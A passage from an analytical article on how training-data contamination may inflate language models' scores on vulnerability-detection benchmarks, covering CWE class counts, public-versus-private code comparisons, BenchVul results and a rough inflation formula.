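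| Path traversal (CWE-22) | An attacker reaches a file outside the permitted folder | 967 | 6 | 10 |
| OS command injection (CWE-78) | An attacker's text becomes part of an operating-system command | 748 | 9 | 20 |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | The program reads memory beyond the end of the data | 653 | 8 | 3 |
| Use after free (CWE-416) | The program uses memory it has already released | 642 | 7 | 14 |

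Cross-site scripting has more than a quarter of the records that Helme counted for the 25 classes. Its record count is also more than twice the 3,199 mappings that MITRE's *2025 “On the Cusp” Weaknesses Insights* (2025) reports for the next fifteen classes combined. MITRE's data contained 571 classes, so most have very few records.

The counts are approximate, and those for memory errors may be too low. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) explains that the ranking multiplies a class's frequency by its average severity. MITRE ranks out-of-bounds writes fifth and stack-based buffer overflows fourteenth, but Helme counted 500 out-of-bounds writes and 827 stack-based overflows. For both the ranking and the counts to be right, out-of-bounds writes would need a severity score about 1.65 times as high. Helme more likely missed some out-of-bounds writes.

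Year-to-year changes also partly reflect labelling. In one year, the number of cross-site scripting records rose by more than 3,000, and the share of CVE records whose publisher supplied a weakness class rose from 53 to 67 percent.

A class with many CVE records doesn't necessarily have many well-known cases. The Stack reports that more than 8,000 of the 48,185 CVEs published in 2025 were cross-site scripting flaws, and that Patchstack, a WordPress plugin security company, assigned 7,007 CVE numbers. Garrity told the publication that most of the cross-site scripting bugs came from WordPress plugins and older vulnerabilities. A flaw in a small plugin is unlikely to have much written about it beyond its CVE record.

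Exploited flaws attract alerts and technical analyses, so the KEV column is a better, though still crude, indicator of how many cases are well known. By these figures, attackers have exploited about 27 in every 1,000 recorded OS command injection flaws, compared with 1 in 1,000 for cross-site scripting.

### More skill and more cases to recall

A heavily documented class gives a model more cases to recall, but also more examples to learn from. In CWE-Trace, for example, fine-tuning helped mainly with the five classes that one training set covered, even on CVEs from 2025 that the models hadn't trained on.

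A model's skill at finding a class of flaw probably depends on the number and variety of examples in its training data, while its recall of a particular flaw depends more on how often that flaw appears there. Suppose one class has 5,000 flaws in obscure plugins, each described once, and another has 100 flaws, five of which have hundreds of write-ups each. A model could become very good at finding flaws of the first class while remembering almost none of the 5,000. It might recall the five famous flaws in the second class but be poor at finding new ones.

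When a weakness class has many similar cases, such as missing escape functions in WordPress plugins, a model may also remember the pattern but not the individual cases. If so, contamination may inflate scores only a little for the classes at the top of MITRE's list.

The amount of inflation then depends largely on which cases the test builders choose. Scores on a test of the second class would be badly inflated if the test contained mostly the five famous flaws, and hardly inflated if it contained only the other 95. You can't determine which cases a test contains from counts of CVE records.

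### Public code against private code

Testing models on private code should remove the effect of recall, because the training data shouldn't contain the code, the fixes or any write-ups. *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* (Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, 2025) compares 100 public flaws with 35 private ones. The public flaws come from CWE-Bench-Java, a collection of 120 open-source Java projects with one CVE each. The researchers dropped 20 projects for reasons such as files that were too long for some models.

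The private flaws all come from Teamscale, a commercial software-quality tool with more than 1.7 million lines of Java and TypeScript. Its maker, CQSE, employs two of the five researchers. The company tracks security bugs internally and doesn't publish them as CVEs, but security experts inside or outside the company confirmed every flaw in the set.

For each case, the researchers gave the model the complete vulnerable version of every source file that the fix had changed. They asked it to list vulnerabilities and the methods that would need fixing. The answer key was the set of methods that the developers had changed.

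One public case is CVE-2018-1002201, a path traversal flaw of the type known as Zip Slip. The program unpacks a ZIP archive by adding each file's name to the path of an output folder. An attacker can name a file `../../startup.sh`, where each `..` means "go up one folder", so that the program writes it outside the output folder. The developers fixed this in the `process` method, which now rejects a name if the resulting path is outside that folder. A model gets the case right if it names `process`, which it could do either by recalling the CVE or by applying the general rule about checking file names in archives.

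The grading was lenient. A model found the flaw if any vulnerability it reported included at least one of the changed methods, whatever explanation it had in mind. Every reported vulnerability that included none of them counted as a false report. These are the results for all five models:

| Model | Precision, public | Precision, private | Recall, public | Recall, private | F1, public | F1, private |
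|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| o3-mini | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Every model did worse on the private code by every measure. Mean precision fell from 56 to 34 percent, and F1 fell by a little over 20 points. The drop in precision was statistically significant for all models except Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had no significant drop on any measure.

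A significant difference means only that scores on the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. Dozono and colleagues treat it as a sign of contamination, but the test would give the same result if the private flaws were harder to find.

The rate of false reports suggests that the private code differed in other ways. The precision and recall figures work out to about 0.6 false reports per public case and 1.0 per private case. Memory could explain some of that increase, if a model that recognizes a known case reports only the remembered flaw. But the private files may also have been longer or more complicated, which would give a model more places to suspect a problem. Some of the "false" reports could also be real flaws that the fix didn't address.

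### Access control and injection

The researchers also divided the flaws into two broad classes. The F1 scores were:

| Model | Access control, public | Access control, private | Injection, public | Injection, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
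| o3-mini | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

On average, F1 fell by 27 points for access control and 16 for injection. GPT-4o lost more than 30 points on access control but did slightly better on private injection flaws than on public ones. Taken at face value, the table suggests that contamination inflates access control scores more than injection scores.

But the label "access control" covers different flaws in the two sets. All 46 public cases are path traversal, which Dozono and colleagues put under access control because it concerns access to files outside a restricted folder. The 25 private cases have no CWE numbers, and the researchers used broad classes because Teamscale had too few flaws of the specific types found in the public set. The private cases are therefore a broader mix, presumably including flaws such as missing permission checks.

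A path traversal flaw is often visible in a few lines, where the program builds a file path from a name it received and never checks the result. To notice a missing permission check, a model has to know who should be allowed to do what, and that information may be in a file it wasn't given. Models could therefore do much worse on missing permission checks even if they had never seen an example of either flaw.

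The injection classes match better, although the public side still combines OS command injection, cross-site scripting and code injection. The main problem is that the private side has only 10 cases, so finding one more flaw would raise a model's recall by 10 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o each found 7 of the 10, while Gemini 1.5 Pro found only 1.

With so few cases, the difference between the classes could be chance. Mean recall fell by 28 points for access control and 15 for injection, a difference of 13 points. The margin of error on that difference is about 17 points if the five models' results were independent, and closer to 40 if the models all tended to find and miss the same flaws. The result is compatible with contamination affecting both classes equally, or affecting injection more.

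### One company's code

The comparison also uses Teamscale alone to represent private code. The 35 flaws share a development team and a coding style, so they aren't 35 independent tests. If a model gets Teamscale's permission checks wrong, it may miss several flaws for the same reason. The 100 public flaws come from 100 projects, so an error about one project affects only one case.

Teamscale's developers also use code review and automated security scanners, which probably catch many of the simpler flaws before anyone records them as security bugs. The recorded bugs would then be a harder set. Some open-source projects use the same safeguards, but others are maintained by a few volunteers.

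Even if a private set matched the public one in difficulty, the difference in scores would reflect more than memory of known flaws, because a model may also know an open-source project's code and documentation from training.

Closed-source code doesn't always lower models' scores, at least on tasks other than finding flaws. Ahmed, Bird and colleagues, whose earlier work Dozono and colleagues cite, tested models on completing and summarizing open- and closed-source code. The models did significantly worse on closed-source code in C++ but not in C#.

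A fairer test of the class result would use path traversal flaws from several private codebases, with enough of them to compare with the 46 public ones. Dozono and colleagues plan to add more closed-source systems. They are keeping the current set off the internet so that it doesn't become training data, but will share it with individual research groups.

### The split at 2023

The researchers also split the public flaws by the year of the CVE record, with 81 from before 2023 and 19 from 2023 onwards. This comparison avoids some of the problems above because both groups come from many open-source projects and path traversal makes up almost the same share of each, 46 and 47 percent.

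| Model | Stated cutoff | F1, before 2023 | F1, 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | November 2023 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

All five models did worse on the newer flaws, with an average drop in F1 of 13 points, whereas scores stayed level or rose in most of the comparisons by date described earlier. But the drop was significant only for GPT-4o's recall and for o3-mini's recall and F1. These are three of fifteen comparisons, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The newer group also has only 19 flaws. GPT-4o found 11 of them, and finding three more would have almost closed its gap in recall.

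The dividing date also doesn't match the models' training cutoffs. The newer CVEs all date from 2023 except one from 2024. Every 2023 flaw was public before Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cutoff, and the newer group may include flaws published in the nine or so months before the GPT-4o and o3-mini cutoffs. For the two Claude models, the split therefore mostly compares older and newer flaws that were all public before the cutoff.

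The two models with the earliest cutoff had the largest drops, which offers some support for contamination. Gemini 1.5 Pro fits this pattern less well, since its cutoff is only a month later but its recall was 0.42 in both groups. The newer group has only 9 path traversal and 10 injection flaws, too few to draw any conclusions about individual classes.

### BenchVul and independent test data

In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) tested whether detectors keep their scores on the 25 classes in MITRE's 2024 list of top-ranked weaknesses when the test data come from a different source than the training data. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who tested obfuscation.) They fine-tuned six small models on public vulnerability datasets, then tested each model first on held-out functions from the same dataset and then on BenchVul, a new benchmark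 with 50 vulnerable and 50 fixed functions per class.

Half of BenchVul's functions are safe, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. These are the results for UniXcoder:

| Training data | Accuracy on the same dataset | Accuracy on BenchVul |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.776 | 0.519 |
| CVEfixes | 0.713 | 0.607 |
| VulnPatchPairs | 0.595 | 0.523 |
| CleanVul | 0.665 | 0.695 |
| DiverseVul | 0.588 | 0.619 |
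| TitanVul | 0.584 | 0.767 |

After training on BigVul, UniXcoder did only slightly better than guessing on the new benchmark. It labelled about 89 percent of the functions as vulnerable, so it found most of the flaws but also flagged most of the fixed code. Earlier studies cited in the paper judged only 25 percent of BigVul's vulnerability labels to be valid. A model trained on BigVul probably learned quirks that help only on BigVul's own test functions.

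The drop isn't universal, though. UniXcoder did slightly better on BenchVul after training on CleanVul or DiverseVul, and much better after training on TitanVul, a dataset the researchers built. TitanVul and BenchVul draw on the same seven public sources, and language models helped select the examples for both. The researchers removed duplicates between them, but the two sets are still more alike than two independent collections would be.

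BenchVul is independent of the fine-tuning data, but that doesn't rule out a large model recalling a famous CVE. Many of BenchVul's functions come from public CVEs, so a general-purpose model may well have seen them in pretraining. A high BenchVul score from such a model would be no safer from contamination than a score on the original datasets.

The results by class show that the number of examples alone doesn't predict performance. After training on TitanVul, UniXcoder's accuracy was 0.93 on both SQL injection and command injection (CWE-77), but only 0.58 on use after free. SQL injection is common in public datasets, while Li and colleagues describe command injection as rare. A model could learn to detect command injection from the closely related OS command injection flaws. Use after free is hard to judge from one function because the program may release the memory in one place and use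 it in another.

Some differences between classes may come from how the test cases were made. When a class had too few real examples, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, which GPT-4o and then a person checked. Their combined data had only 21 real examples of hard-coded credentials (CWE-798), which are passwords or keys written directly into the code. So at least 29 of the 50 test pairs for that class must be synthetic.

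When the researchers added 100 synthetic examples per class to the training data, UniXcoder's accuracy on hard-coded credentials rose from 0.60 to 0.83, and its overall accuracy from 0.767 to 0.874. The model may have learned more about rare flaws from the extra examples. But they came from the same generation process as some of the test cases, so it may also have learned patterns typical of that process's output. This kind of inflation doesn't require exact copies, and it would be strongest in the rarest classes, where most of the test cases are synthetic.

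The class labels in the public datasets can also be unreliable. The researchers found that the labels matched current NVD entries for only 75 percent of samples in PrimeVul, 71 percent in BigVul and 43 percent in DiverseVul. A study that uses the older labels to report results by class may therefore count some samples in the wrong class.

### A rough estimate of the inflation

A simple formula shows why the number of documents alone doesn't determine how much a class is inflated:

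inflation = e × r × (1 − p)

Here *e* is the share of test cases the model was exposed to, *r* is the chance that it recalls the answer to such a case, and *p* is the share of flaws it would find without memory. The formula includes 1 − *p* because memory can raise the detection rate only on flaws the model would otherwise miss.

These values are illustrative and don't come from measurements:

| Kind of test | e | r | p | Inflation |
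|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known cases of medium difficulty | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 9 points |
| Obscure cases that are hard to find | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 2 points |
| Well-known cases that are easy to find | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 1 point |

The last row has the same exposure and recall as the first, but the model would find 95 percent of the flaws without remembering them. As *p* approaches 1, inflation shrinks towards zero, however much the model remembers. Scores for a well-documented class may therefore be inflated very little, because the documentation has also made the model good at finding such flaws. Scores should be most inflated for flaws that are easy to remember and hard to find by analysis. The class name is only a rough guide to which flaws fit that description. On HoF-Bench, for instance, models found far more of the authorization and authentication flaws in JavaScript than in C.

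The formula assumes that a model is just as likely to remember a flaw it could have found as one it would have missed. In the first row, where the model recalls 18 percent of all cases, the inflation could range from zero, if it would have found all of those flaws anyway, to 18 points, if it would have missed them all. Famous flaws are often simple to explain, as Heartbleed is, which would put the true figure below 9 points. The formula also covers only the detection rate, not precision.

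You can run the formula backwards on the Teamscale results to estimate how many public cases the models remembered. This assumes that private recall measures what the models can do without memory, and that memory explains the whole gap. Mean recall on access control flaws was 0.72 in public code and 0.44 in private code, so the models would have remembered half of the public cases (0.28 / 0.56). For injection flaws, with recall of 0.63 and 0.48, the estimate is 28 percent.

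Those rates seem high for a set of mostly ordinary CVEs. Evertz and colleagues found no sign that models had memorized PrimeVul's commit messages, although their test required more exact recall. Differences in difficulty more likely account for a good part of the gap, especially for access control.

A tester would need about 480 exposed and 480 unexposed flaws of equal difficulty in each class to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 9-point inflation over a detection rate of 50 percent. Teamscale supplied 25 flaws for access control and 10 for injection.
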